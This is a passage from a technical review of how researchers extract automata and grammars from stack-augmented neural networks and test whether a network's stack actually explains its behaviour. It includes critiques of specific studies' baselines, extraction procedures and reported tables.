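which generates aⁿbⁿ for every n. For Dyck-2 the fragments are loops that read `()` or `[]`, and four of the rules state which loop can go inside which.

In practice, the first few automata in a sequence are often wrong, and the network's mistakes add fragments that don't belong. Yellin and Weiss therefore count how often each fragment is added and ignore any that is added only once. Their results were much worse without this filter.

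They tested the method on 15 languages. For each one, they trained a small LSTM, with two layers of ten units, to predict the next symbol in samples from a known grammar. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave each of its symbols at least a threshold probability and gave the end of the string enough probability too. They inspected the extracted grammars themselves and judged ten correct, one partly correct and four wrong.

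Three of the four failures involved fragments with alternatives. In one language, the closing part could be either `ef` or `gh`. L* added `ef` in its seventh automaton and `gh` only in the eighth, and the inference algorithm could not combine the two steps into one rule. The fourth failure came from noise, and the extracted grammar didn't keep the brackets balanced. The partial success was Dyck-3, where some nestings appeared too rarely to yield a rule and a wrong fragment happened to appear twice. The algorithm inferred Dyck-4 correctly, so chance plays some part in these results.

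The method also can't express every context-free language. For example, it can't represent wxwᴿ, a string followed by a fixed middle and then the string's reversal, which is close to the palindrome language that Sun and colleagues extracted.

Yellin and Weiss's grammar departs from its network more than Sun and colleagues' machine does. The grammar allows unlimited nesting, while the LSTM can handle only limited nesting. Yellin and Weiss accept this openly because they want a grammar that generalises what the network has learned. They extrapolate the recursion in P → aPb from a finite number of automata that approximate the network. The rule describes how these automata grew, but it can't show where the network stops following the pattern.

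### A correct grammar from a faulty network

The choice of queries can hide even large errors. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (Barbot, Bollig and colleagues, 2021) extracts visibly pushdown grammars, in which the input symbol alone determines whether the machine pushes or pops. This property holds for Dyck languages but not for marked palindromes.

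The learner works with trees that show which closing bracket matches which opening one. A badly nested string has no such tree, so the learner records it as rejected without running the network on it.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, checked what this shortcut conceals. They applied their own version of the method to a transformer trained on Dyck-1, and the extracted grammar was exactly right, with two rules. When they also put badly nested strings to the network, it accepted 33 of 78. A second learner, which used those answers to choose further queries, found 9,535 accepted strings among 12,001. Some had too many opening brackets and some too many closing ones.

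The learner's search determined which strings it tried, so those figures don't give an overall error rate. But accepting a single badly nested string is enough to show that the network doesn't recognise Dyck-1. The extracted grammar was correct about well-nested strings but didn't cover the rest, so a reader who saw only the grammar would have concluded that the network had learned the language. On 15 artificial targets that did follow such grammars, the same check produced no false positives in 24,228 queries about badly nested strings.

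### Networks designed to be read

Designers can make a network discrete from the start instead of rounding it after training. *The Neural State Pushdown Automata* (Mali, Ororbia and Giles, 2019) keeps the multiplicative controller of the 1990s but replaces the continuous stack with an ordinary one. Each state unit is either 0 or 1, and each action is −1, 0 or 1. The weights that connect a state, a stack symbol and an input to the next state can therefore serve as a table of rules.

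Experimenters can also use the table to insert known rules before training. If they know that state j should lead to state i for a given input and stack symbol, they can set the corresponding weight to a large positive value. Training can still change this weight.

Mali and colleagues trained on strings of up to 21 symbols and tested on strings of up to 60. These are the percentages of test strings that three designs misclassified:

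| Language | Continuous stack of the 1990s | Joulin and Mikolov's network, rounded | Neural State Pushdown Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes | 7.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 15.25 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| aⁿbⁿcbᵐaᵐ | 17.49 | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| aⁿ⁺ᵐbⁿcᵐ | 55.28 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Brackets | 29.21 | 3.97 | 0.88 |

The discrete design did best throughout, but rounding alone accounts for much of the improvement. Joulin and Mikolov's network misclassified 58.66% of the strings in aⁿ⁺ᵐbⁿcᵐ before rounding and 0.79% after. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the discrete design, because Mali and colleagues gave their own models inserted rules and a special form of training noise. Finding an inserted rule in the weights is no evidence that the network discovered it.

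The gain in training speed from inserted rules was modest in the direct comparison. At best, the rules cut training time roughly in half.

Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández, in *Recurrent Neural Network based Counter Automata* (2024), keep everything continuous during training but push it towards discreteness. Their network has no hidden state in the usual sense. It holds a probability qⱼ for each of 20 states and a probability sₖ for each symbol that could be on top of the stack, and it computes a score for each next state l:

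zₗ = Σ xᵢ qⱼ sₖ Wᵢⱼₖₗ

where x marks the current input symbol. A softmax turns the scores into the new state probabilities. A second set of weights chooses among push, pop, stay and reset in the same way. An extra term in the loss penalises any combination of input, state and stack symbol whose outcome is uncertain, so training favours rules with a single result.

When the network puts all its probability on one state, the corresponding row of W gives the next-state probabilities. When the probability is spread over several states, the formula averages scores instead of probabilities, which can give a different result. Suppose two states are equally likely, one giving scores of 4 and 0 for two possible next states and the other giving 0 and 0. A probabilistic automaton would move to the first of these next states with probability 0.74, but the network assigns it 0.88. The weights are an exact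 description only after training has removed most of the uncertainty about the current state.

According to Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández, training produced deterministic automata for aⁿbⁿ, balanced brackets and seven standard regular languages. After training on brackets nested up to 13 deep, the networks stayed accurate at far greater depths, while an LSTM learned faster but failed on very deep strings. Because the network can push only one symbol onto its stack, it is a counter machine and can't learn Dyck-2.

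Even a fully readable machine can behave unexpectedly. Regular languages need no stack, but the networks used it for all but the simplest of them, letting one state represent several situations with different stack contents. This gave the automata fewer states, so counting only the states would underestimate how much the machine remembered.

### Does extraction give the same answer twice?

Ideally, two networks that learn the same language from different random initializations should yield the same automaton. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) examined this for finite automata by training ten networks per language and extracting automata from each network using 13 different numbers of clusters. Both the initialization and the number of clusters affected how well extraction worked, and it was hard to tell which mattered more.

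Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, compared clustering with L* on a much larger scale. They trained 3,600 networks without external stacks on seven regular languages and four Dyck languages, using ten random starts per setting. For fully trained networks and regular languages, the two methods gave automata of similar accuracy but very different sizes. For example, an automaton needs four states to recognize strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Clustering usually gave fewer than ten states for this language, but L* sometimes gave more than 200.

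The gap between clustering and L* widened when Dave and colleagues stopped training early, at about 85% accuracy. Clustering still produced fairly stable automata, while L* sometimes failed to produce a valid one. On the Dyck languages, some automata from L* did worse than guessing. Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is more reliable.

That conclusion depends on what extraction is for. They measured how well each automaton recognised the target language, not how closely it matched its network. They also extracted five automata per network by clustering and kept the one that scored best on validation strings, so they again used the right answers to choose. L* is meant to reproduce the network's own behaviour, including its mistakes. A network that is wrong on 15% of strings may have no compact description, and an automaton with 200 states might be the more faithful one. It might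 also be an artefact of L*, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav acknowledge handles noise badly. Measuring how closely each automaton agrees with its network would help decide between these possibilities.

The network that classifies strings best is not necessarily the easiest to extract an automaton from. On the Dyck languages, GRUs, a simplified relative of the LSTM, classified best, but networks whose controller multiplies state and input, like those of Sun and colleagues, yielded the most accurate and stable automata. None of these automata could be fully correct for a Dyck language, so the study compares approximations. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on extracted pushdown automata.

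*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) tests stability within a single network. It runs the network on strings several orders of magnitude longer than the training strings, and perturbs the hidden state to see whether it returns to its cluster. If it does, replacing the cluster with a single state would be justified, because small deviations would shrink instead of accumulating as they did in the palindrome run.

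### Checking that two machines agree

Once an explicit machine has been extracted, a natural next step is to check whether it recognises the same language as the textbook machine. This is routine for finite automata, because two automata recognise the same language if and only if minimising them gives identical diagrams, but it is much harder for machines with a stack.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of context-free grammars whether they generate the same language. The standard proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts, which is known as the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a context-free grammar that generates every string except complete records of runs in which the machine halts. If the machine never halts, there are no such records and the grammar generates all strings. An algorithm that could compare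 this grammar with one that generates all strings would therefore solve the halting problem.

Sun and colleagues cite this limit to explain why their merging step isn't guaranteed to produce the smallest machine. But all their machines are deterministic, and the proof doesn't apply to those. Whether equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata was still open when they wrote, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is. An algorithm can therefore decide, in principle, whether the seven-state palindrome machine is equivalent to its three-state textbook counterpart, although the known general methods have enormous worst-case running times. An unmarked palindrome language needs a nondeterministic machine, for which there is no such guarantee.

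Merging states as Sun and colleagues do is a partial substitute. Two machines that reduce to the same diagram take the same stack actions on every input and recognise the same language, but machines with different diagrams may also recognise the same language, as the palindrome machines do. Testing all strings up to longer and longer lengths will eventually find any difference between two languages, but it can never prove that they are the same.

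All of this concerns two explicit machines. Comparing a machine with the network it came from is another matter, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav considered an exact check "likely to be intractable", as *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) recounts. Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. da Silva and Yovine draw

n = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random trees for the i-th check and accept the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. Over the whole procedure, the chance of accepting an automaton that disagrees on more than a share ε of such trees is then at most δ. With both set to 0.05, as in their transformer experiment, the formula requires 74 trees for the first check. Deeply nested strings may make up far less than 5% of the sample, so an automaton can pass and still be wrong about all of them.

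## Stack records from networks trained on natural language

An observer can check each push and pop of a network trained on a bracket language against a textbook automaton, but English has no agreed automaton. Linguists have annotated many sentences with trees that group the words into phrases, but different sequences of stack actions can build the same tree. One parser might push every word and pop when a phrase is complete, while another might push a symbol for each phrase still to come. Researchers therefore have to interpret a stack record from a network trained on English before they can compare it with a tree.

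### Push strengths in a Wikipedia model

Merrill and colleagues trained small language models on English Wikipedia. Each model had a strength stack and an LSTM controller with 100 units. In the version they analysed most closely, the pop strength was always 1 and the controller set a push strength between 0 and 4. A second version fixed the push strength at 1 and let the pop strength vary.

In the first version, the push strengths varied with the words' grammatical categories. They clustered tightly around 0.5 after nouns and were usually above 2.5 after verbs. Among common verbs, strengths were high for transitive verbs, which take an object, and low for intransitive ones. Prepositions, which also need a noun phrase after them, typically got higher strengths than determiners and adjectives. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the stack keeps track of unfinished phrases, such as one that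 starts with a transitive verb and still needs its object.

The rules of the strength stack fit this interpretation. If every step pops a strength of 1, the push strength determines how long a vector stays on the stack. Suppose the controller pushes a verb's vector with strength 3 and the vector for every later word with strength 0.5. The next pop takes 1 from the verb. Each later pop removes the 0.5 left by the previous word, then takes 0.5 from the verb. Over the next five words the verb's strength is 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas the vector of a noun pushed with strength 0.5 is gone after one word.

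But this works more like a timer than a parser. The pop strength never changes, so the network can't time the verb's removal to the end of its object. The timing may still roughly follow the sentence's structure, because long objects often contain prepositions or verbs of their own, whose stronger pushes protect the first verb from later pops.

The stack did not improve prediction. The usual measure for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 92 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 92 equally likely words. An LSTM without a stack reached 91.69, compared with 92.81 for the model with variable pushes and 128.28 for the one with variable pops. When the models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, the LSTM was again slightly ahead of the variable-push model, with 93.95% accuracy against 93.59%.

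Merrill and colleagues also trained separate networks only to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The overall scores were almost identical, but some of the stack networks did better when several nouns came between the subject and the verb:

| Network | Three nouns in between | Four nouns | Five nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable push, pop fixed | 83.42% | 79.50% | 71.07% |
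| Variable pop, push fixed | 86.59% | 84.14% | 71.70% |
| Variable pop, push from 0 to 1 | 87.47% | 85.56% | 77.99% |
| LSTM | 84.30% | 78.61% | 74.21% |

They cite these results as evidence that the structural information on the stack is useful. However, the design with the readable pushes (first row) does no better than the LSTM overall. They found the clearest gains in networks with variable pops, but the pushes they interpreted came from a different network, a language model trained on a different task.

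### From push strengths to a tree

To compare the record with the linguists' trees, Merrill and colleagues used a procedure from earlier work on language models. It takes one number per word, called the syntactic distance, which represents how sharply the sentence divides between that word and the one before it. They used the push strength as this number, assuming that a strong push marks the start of a large phrase.

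The procedure splits the sentence just before the word with the largest number. The words before the split form one branch, and the chosen word and everything after it form the other. The procedure then repeats this separately for the words before the chosen word and the words after it.

Take "the dog chased a cat", with invented push strengths in line with the averages above:

| Word | the | dog | chased | a | cat |
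|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push strength | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The largest value belongs to "chased", so the first division separates "the dog" from "chased a cat". Within the second part, "chased" stands on one side and "a cat" on the other. The remaining pairs need no further decision, and the tree is

((the dog) (chased (a cat)))

which is the standard analysis.

Full stops cause systematic errors. A full stop takes no object, so the network gives it a weak push, say 0.1. The procedure then has to divide "a cat ." and puts the largest value, "a", on its own, which gives

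((the dog) (chased (a (cat .))))

The reference trees attach the full stop much higher, for example to the sentence as a whole. Judged against that attachment, only two of the tree's five phrases are still correct, "the dog" and the complete sentence. To attach the full stop there, the network would have to give it the strongest push in the sentence, even though no words follow it. The error therefore comes from equating pushes with distances and isn't evidence that the network groups the full stop with "cat".

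Prepositional phrases, by contrast, attach too high. In "dogs like pictures of Rome", suppose "like" gets 2.6 and "of" gets 2.9. The procedure splits the sentence before "of" and produces ((dogs (like pictures)) (of Rome)), although "of Rome" belongs with "pictures". Merrill and colleagues suspect that the network gives prepositions a fairly fixed push strength, whatever their role in the sentence.

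The push strengths may therefore depend mostly on individual words. A lookup table that assigned 3 to "chased" and 0.5 to "cat" would produce the same trees without any memory of the sentence. One could test this by replacing each push strength with that word's average across the corpus and rebuilding the trees. If the score barely changed, the trees would be evidence that the network had learned which words take objects, but not that it had analysed the particular sentence.

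### How closely the trees match

The standard score is F1, which combines the share of extracted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that were extracted. Here both sets of trees are binary, so the two have the same number of phrases and F1 is in effect the percentage that match. Merrill and colleagues used sentences from the Wall Street Journal:

| Source of the trees | F1 |
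|---|---|
| Push strengths, pop fixed | 31.2 |
| Pop strengths, push fixed | 16.0 |
| Purely right-branching trees | 13.1 |
| Purely left-branching trees | 7.3 |
| PRPN-UP | 26.3 |
| PRPN-LM | 37.4 |

The last two rows are for language models with a built-in component that computes syntactic distances. Their scores come from *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2018). The score of 26.3 is an average over random starts. The best run in that setting reached 30.8, so the variable-push model's lead over PRPN-UP may be small.

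A right-branching tree groups each word with everything after it, as in (the (dog (chased (a cat)))). The procedure returns this tree if all push strengths are equal, so Merrill and colleagues treat the 18.1-point gap between 31.2 and 13.1 as a measure of the syntactic information in the pushes.

That probably overstates it. Every phrase in a right-branching tree runs to the end of the sentence and so includes the full stop, while most phrases in the reference trees end earlier. The baseline is therefore weak for a reason that has little to do with English phrase structure. Random push strengths would produce many phrases that end before the full stop, and some would match the reference trees by chance.

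### The procedure's own preferences

Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, found that this tree-building procedure favours right-branching trees. A three-word sentence becomes (1 (2 3)) if the first word has the largest number, and also if the second does, because the second word then joins the third. It becomes ((1 2) 3) only if the third word has the largest number. Random numbers therefore produce the right-branching tree two times out of three.

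The procedure also can't build every tree. In one of Dyer and colleagues' examples, "some trees grow branches leftwards", the correct analysis is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). Dividing the sentence before "grow" requires "grow" to have the largest number, but the procedure then separates "grow" from everything after it, so it can never form the phrase "grow branches". The number of trees it can build for n words is

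aₙ = 2aₙ₋₁ + a₂aₙ₋₃ + a₃aₙ₋₄ + … + aₙ₋₂a₁

with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and, for three words, only the first term. For five words this gives 13 of the 14 possible binary trees, and for ten words 2,327 of 4,862. The share keeps falling towards zero as sentences get longer.

Dyer and colleagues estimated how much the right-branching preference raises F1 on English. On full-length Wall Street Journal sentences, trees built from random numbers had an expected F1 of 19.9, compared with 18.3 for trees drawn uniformly from all possible trees. On sentences of up to ten words, the figures were 37.5 and 33.7.

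These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Merrill and colleagues, because the two groups may have prepared the sentences differently. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) warns that such differences make scores hard to compare across papers. Still, 19.9 is well above the right-branching baseline of 13.1. It is also above the 16.0 from pop strengths, so the pop-strength score may be no better than chance. The 31.2 from push strengths is probably too high for chance or the procedure's bias to explain.

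Whether the chosen word joins the left-hand or right-hand part is decided outside the network, but it can matter much more once the numbers come from a trained model. Dyer and colleagues applied the procedure to an ordinary LSTM, using the total activity of its forget gates as the number for each word. With the same network and numbers, F1 was 47.0 when the chosen word joined the right-hand part and 33.8 when it joined the left-hand part. For push strengths, there is at least an independent reason to choose the right-hand part, since a transitive verb belongs with the object that follows it.

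The same result also weakens the case that a stack makes syntax easier to find. The LSTM had no stack, yet it scored 47.0, close to the 47.7 of an LSTM variant built to mimic phrase structure. But the LSTM was far larger than the stack model and was trained on newspaper text rather than Wikipedia, so comparing its score with the stack model's 31.2 would be unfair. A fair test would require training both models at the same size on the same data, then extracting trees from the LSTM's forget gates and the stack model's push strengths.

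### Separating the procedure from the network

The most useful control would be to shuffle the push strengths within each sentence before building the tree. Shuffling would keep the procedure and the range of strengths the same and remove only the match between words and strengths. The difference between the original and shuffled scores would then measure the network's contribution, including what it has learned about individual words.

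A second control is an untrained network. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) compared trees from pre-trained transformers with those from a transformer with random weights, and the pre-trained models did substantially better. In the same paper, building a preference for right-branching trees into the extraction procedure raised the pre-trained models' F1 by up to ten points, without any change to the models.

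*On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) proposes a third control, reversing the word order. Reversed English branches to the left, so a method with no branching bias should parse both versions equally well. This control suits the stack model less well because its controller reads from left to right. In reversed English, the controller would read the object before the verb, and pushing the verb strongly would serve no purpose. A lower score could then come from the network's behavior as well as from bias in the method.

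Researchers could also remove the bias instead of measuring it. Dyer and colleagues point out that a procedure can reach every tree if it scores the gaps between words rather than the words, but they saw no obvious quantity in an ordinary network to use as the score. Push strengths could serve as the score, because Merrill and colleagues already define them as distances between neighbouring words. After dividing a sentence before "grow", a gap-based procedure would compare only the gaps inside "grow branches leftwards", and could next divide that phrase before "leftwards".

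### Turning statements into questions

More recent studies mostly measure a network's outputs to test whether a stack changes what the network learns about syntax. In their experiments on syntactic generalisation, DuSell and Cotterell used training data that fit two different rules for forming questions. To turn "my dog does bark" into a question, a network can move either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front. For "the dogs that do bark don't bite", the first rule gives "don't the dogs that do bark bite?" and the second gives "do the dogs that bark don't bite?". In training, the networks only had to form questions from sentences for which both rules give the same result. The generalisation test contained 10,000 sentences for which the results differ.

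All the networks had about 200,000 parameters, and DuSell and Cotterell trained five of each kind. They scored each network by the average probability it gave to the complete output that each rule predicts, and also by the probability of the correct first word. None of the recurrent designs averaged above 47% even on ordinary test sentences, with or without a stack. The transformers were nearly perfect on those, and their results on the generalisation test were:

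| Transformer | Whole question, main-clause rule | Whole question, first-auxiliary rule | Correct first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 22.2% | 69.7% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% |

A nondeterministic stack clearly helps here, although the best result had a standard deviation of 19 points across the five runs. The benefit depends on the task. When the networks had to change verbs from past to present tense using "do" and "does", one nondeterministic stack raised the score for the structural rule from 14.5% to 41.6%, but the rival rule still scored 52.1%. In a version without these auxiliaries, every transformer strongly favored the rival rule. When forming German questions, the same design always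 chose the right verb to start with, but assigned the complete correct question a probability of only 0.4%.

DuSell and Cotterell did not inspect the stacks, so their results are evidence about the behavior of whole networks, in which most layers still use ordinary attention. The successful networks may have pushed something at the start of the relative clause and popped it at the end, or the stack may have helped less directly. Because the runs varied so much, a good first step would be to compare the stack actions of successful and unsuccessful networks of the same design.

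### Thirty-two artificial languages

*Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, October 2026) tested a construction that should be difficult for stacks. Swiss German allows the word order "we Hans the house helped paint", in which the first noun goes with the first verb, the second with the second, and so on. These links cross, as in w#w, whereas a stack returns the most recent noun first.

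El-Naggar and colleagues generated 32 languages from five two-way choices about word order, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. They trained recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers of about 200,000 parameters, each without a stack, with superposition stacks and with nondeterministic stacks, using five random starts for each language. The training sentences had three to eight words. The seven test sets included longer sentences and four combinations of crossing links with relative clauses. These are the perplexities averaged over all the languages and test sets, where lower is better:

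| Base network | No stack | Superposition stack | Nondeterministic stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 382.8 | 285.5 | 343.8 |
| LSTM | 344.3 | 482.4 | 554.0 |
| Transformer | 315.7 | 321.5 | 346.8 |

Adding a stack improved the plain recurrent network but made the LSTM worse. The recurrent network with a superposition stack performed best of the nine networks. Its perplexity tended to be lower for word orders more common among the world's languages, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.62 on the six harder test sets. El-Naggar and colleagues relate this to the hypothesis that limited memory helps people learn language.

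They also suggest that the more complex designs train less reliably, and the spread of the results supports this explanation. On the longest ordinary sentences, the plain recurrent network had an average perplexity of 346 with a standard deviation of 510 across languages, so a few very bad results must have raised the average. With a superposition stack, the standard deviation was only 76. Part of the stack's advantage may therefore come from preventing some failures rather than from handling crossing links better.

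This study also measured only behaviour. A stack record would be especially informative here, because we can't tell from the perplexities whether the recurrent network uses its stack for the relative clauses or as additional ordinary memory, as some of the networks trained by Hao and colleagues did.

### Random parsing in an invented language

Kato and colleagues came closer to testing the stack actions themselves in a June 2025 study of a game where two networks develop their own language. A sender sees a meaning and writes a message, and a receiver has to reconstruct the meaning. The receiver reads with the type of stack that Merrill and colleagues used. An earlier study had found, surprisingly, that receivers with random parsing actions communicated very well. Kato and colleagues therefore asked why human parsing isn't random, and suspected that the meanings in the earlier study had been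 too simple.

One experiment compared three receivers, with 24 random starts for each setting. The first learned its push, pop and read strengths, the second had all three fixed at 1, and the third drew them at random each time it read a message. The messages' meanings were strings of brackets. The random receiver did reasonably well with one kind of bracket, but with more kinds its accuracy tended to fall below that of the other two.

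Deeper nesting and a larger number of possible meanings can't explain the drop. The strings could be up to 18 symbols long with one kind of bracket, 8 with four kinds and 6 with nine, so the most difficult setting had the shallowest nesting. It also had the fewest possible meanings, about 3,800 compared with about 6,900 in the easiest. However, the receiver had to preserve more information about bracket types and their order.

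However, outperforming random actions is a weak test. The receiver with all strengths fixed at 1 also outperformed them, although its stack never holds more than the newest vector. The result is evidence that unpredictable memory operations make communication harder, not that the learned receiver parsed its messages hierarchically.

In a second experiment, the meanings were lists of attributes and values, and training also rewarded messages that were predictable to the receiver. The random receiver still communicated well. But as its predictions of messages improved on the training data, they got worse on new data, which did not happen with the other two receivers. Kato and colleagues argue that such a receiver would constantly face surprising input, unlike a human.

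They controlled the strengths and measured accuracy and predictability, but did not analyse the strengths that the learned receiver produced, which remain the obvious thing to examine. If these strengths followed the structure of the meanings, they would be evidence of parsing. If they stayed close to 1, the learned receiver would have learned nearly the same method as the fixed one.

### A large model with an inspected stack

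Zhang and colleagues inspected the stack of StackTrans, their 360-million-parameter transformer pre-trained largely on natural language. They ran it on two-digit addition and multiplication, which it solved perfectly, and plotted the average probability of push, pop and no-op at each layer. The early layers mostly pushed, and the later layers popped more. The model pushed more in the middle layers and popped later for multiplication than for addition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model stores intermediate information, retrieves it later, and adapts this pattern to the difficulty of the task.

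Each step in this record is a layer of the network, not a word. Zhang and colleagues run the stack through the layers separately for each word or word fragment, so that all the words can be processed in parallel during training. The stack can receive the output of the first layer, then the second, and so on, but it doesn't carry items from one word to the next, so ordinary attention has to connect the words. A push in layer 5 and a pop in layer 25 therefore can't mark the beginning and end of a phrase.

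One would also expect the overall pattern from almost any working stack in this position. If the stack starts empty for each word, the early layers have nothing to pop, and the later layers can retrieve only what earlier ones have stored. The training loss includes a term that discourages an even split between the three actions, so the training method partly explains why the actions are decisive. The difference between addition and multiplication is more informative, but it comes from averages on two tasks, and one can't tell from those averages what the model stored.

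Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could only push. On one set of validation texts, it had a perplexity of 39.02, compared with 32.89 for the full model and 34.38 for an ordinary transformer. The design therefore learns language better when it can also pop the stack or leave it unchanged. But the plots of stack actions come only from arithmetic, so it is still unknown how the model uses its stack on English sentences.

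## Testing whether a record explains the behaviour

An orderly stack record can seem to justify three claims of different strength. The weakest, resemblance, is that the recorded actions and contents match those of a known algorithm. A stronger claim, reliance, is that the network's outputs depend on what the memory holds. The third, completeness, is that the algorithm accounts for everything the network does, including its mistakes.

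A record of a network's stack actions, stack contents and outputs can show that the network resembles a pushdown automaton, but not that its predictions depend on the stack. For example, an LSTM might learn to handle Dyck-2 strings up to four brackets deep entirely in its hidden state. It could also be attached to a stack that pushes at every opening bracket and pops at every closing one, with the weights that carry the read vector back into the LSTM set to zero. The record would then match a pushdown automaton perfectly and show correct predictions, even though changing the stack's contents would not affect the predictions. A network that does use its stack could produce the same record.

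An observer could spot the zero weights in this invented network. The same weights are rarely zero in a trained network, but the controller may still not use the information that passes through them. Changing the memory during a run and checking whether the output changes tests this directly.

### What each explanation predicts

Take the unfinished Dyck-2 string `([[]]`. Only the first bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. In `[[[]]`, which differs only in its first symbol, it must be `]`. A network that gets both right may have kept the type of the first bracket on its stack, or it may have kept it in its hidden state while the stack merely followed along. Because the output lags one step behind the stack, a change to the memory has to come after the fourth symbol, before the controller reads the fifth. For `([[]]`, the two explanations predict:

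| Intervention | If the stack holds the answer | If the hidden state holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the read vector at the fifth symbol | Can't tell `)` from `]` | Still predicts `)` |
| Swap the stacks of the two runs after the fourth symbol | Predicts `]` | Still predicts `)` |
| Round every action to 0 or 1 | Still predicts `)` | Still predicts `)` |
| Retrain with the memory's weights frozen | Worse, unless the controller can compensate | About as good as before |

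Blanking is the crudest of these tests. The controller may never have received a read vector of zeros, and it could fail for that reason alone. Zeros could have disrupted even Delétang and colleagues' parity network, which stored nothing on its stack, unless its constant read vector was already zero. If empty cells hold 0, the controller may also treat zeros as a sign that no bracket is open. The average read vector, or one from another string, is a better replacement.

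The swap is more informative because it should produce a particular wrong answer. Both stacks come from normal runs and have the same depth, so neither should be unusual input for the controller. The swap must also happen at the right step. In one of the schemes described earlier, the hidden state stores the innermost open bracket and the stack stores the ones around it. Both stacks would then hold only a bottom marker after the fifth symbol, so a swap one step late would wrongly suggest that the stack was unused. If the network stores the answer in both the hidden state and the stack, it may split its probability between `)` and `]`. Swapping the hidden states but not the stacks would help to reveal a copy there.

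Rounding can't distinguish the two explanations on this string. It tests whether partial actions carry information, and its effect is easier to see on long strings or on tasks such as sorting.

To support a claim of completeness, an experimenter would have to repeat the swaps over many pairs of strings and many depths, and the explanation would have to predict the network's errors too. Among the studies described so far, He and Wu came closest to this when they predicted how often their networks would fail when the memory was too short.

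### Training with part of the network frozen

In *Exploring Learnability in Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*, Das and Mali (2024) trained LSTMs and stack networks on seven languages that are not context-free, but kept some weights frozen at their random starting values. Training strings had 40 to 80 symbols, and test strings had up to 400. The scores come from the best of ten random starts.

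The paper is inconsistent about its labels. The abstract credits the gains to frozen memory, while the table captions describe the same columns as networks in which only the memory learned. The plain LSTM, which has no stack, helps to settle the matter. With a supposedly trained controller, its scores on these languages are almost identical to those with only the output layer trained. With "only the memory" trained, they resemble those from full training. The labels therefore most likely name the frozen part, and the table below follows that reading. It gives accuracies on aⁿbⁿcⁿ:

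| Stack | What training could change | 40–100 symbols | 100–200 | 200–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Everything | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Superposition | Everything except memory weights | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Nondeterministic | Everything | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Nondeterministic | Everything except memory weights | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Either | Only the output layer | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

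Das and Mali conclude that training too many parts makes a network unstable. The last row suggests something simpler. A network that always predicts a repeat of the last symbol makes three mistakes on a string from this language, at the first b, at the first c and at the end. On a string of L symbols its accuracy is

1 − 3/(L + 1)

which is 0.96 for 70 symbols, 0.98 for 150 and 0.99 for 300. These are the scores in the table, assuming that accuracy means the share of next symbols predicted correctly. The accuracy rises with length because the changes of symbol become rarer, so a steady 0.99 here is no sign that the network has learned to count.

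The language w#wᴿ#w is a better test because it requires a record of the order of symbols. The first third of each string is random and the rest is predictable, so the best possible accuracy is about 0.83. The fully trained nondeterministic stack network reached 0.82 on strings of 40 to 100 symbols and 0.67 on strings of 200 to 400. With frozen memory weights it scored 0.78 and 0.41, so learning those weights clearly helped. The superposition stack scored 0.79 and 0.48 with full training and 0.78 and 0.50 with frozen memory weights, so learning them made little difference.

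The network could still be using its stack even if freezing the memory's weights at random values leaves its score unchanged. Those weights include the matrix A, which turns the hidden state h into action scores A h. Training can still shape h so that a fixed random A gives the scores the network needs. Kato and colleagues' receiver with random stack strengths was a stricter test in this respect, because the network couldn't control the actions.

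The main result is on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Freezing the memory weights lowered the perplexity of one nondeterministic stack network from 126.5 to 120.5 and that of two superposition networks by 1.7 points each, but raised the perplexity of a fourth stack network from 123.5 to 126.0. A fully trained LSTM did best, at 119.8. The same LSTM appears in the frozen-memory column at 129.8, although it has no stack to freeze. The 10-point gap between the two LSTM results is larger than any of the gains from freezing, so if both results come from equivalent set-ups, the gains may be mostly noise.

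Das and Mali also offer theorems stating that an unstable network ends up no better than random guessing on long strings. They define a network as unstable if it departs from the pushdown automaton in any way. The networks that just repeat the last symbol are unstable by this definition, yet they get more accurate as the strings get longer, so this claim can't hold as generally as stated.

### Shrinking the memory and blocking the way around it

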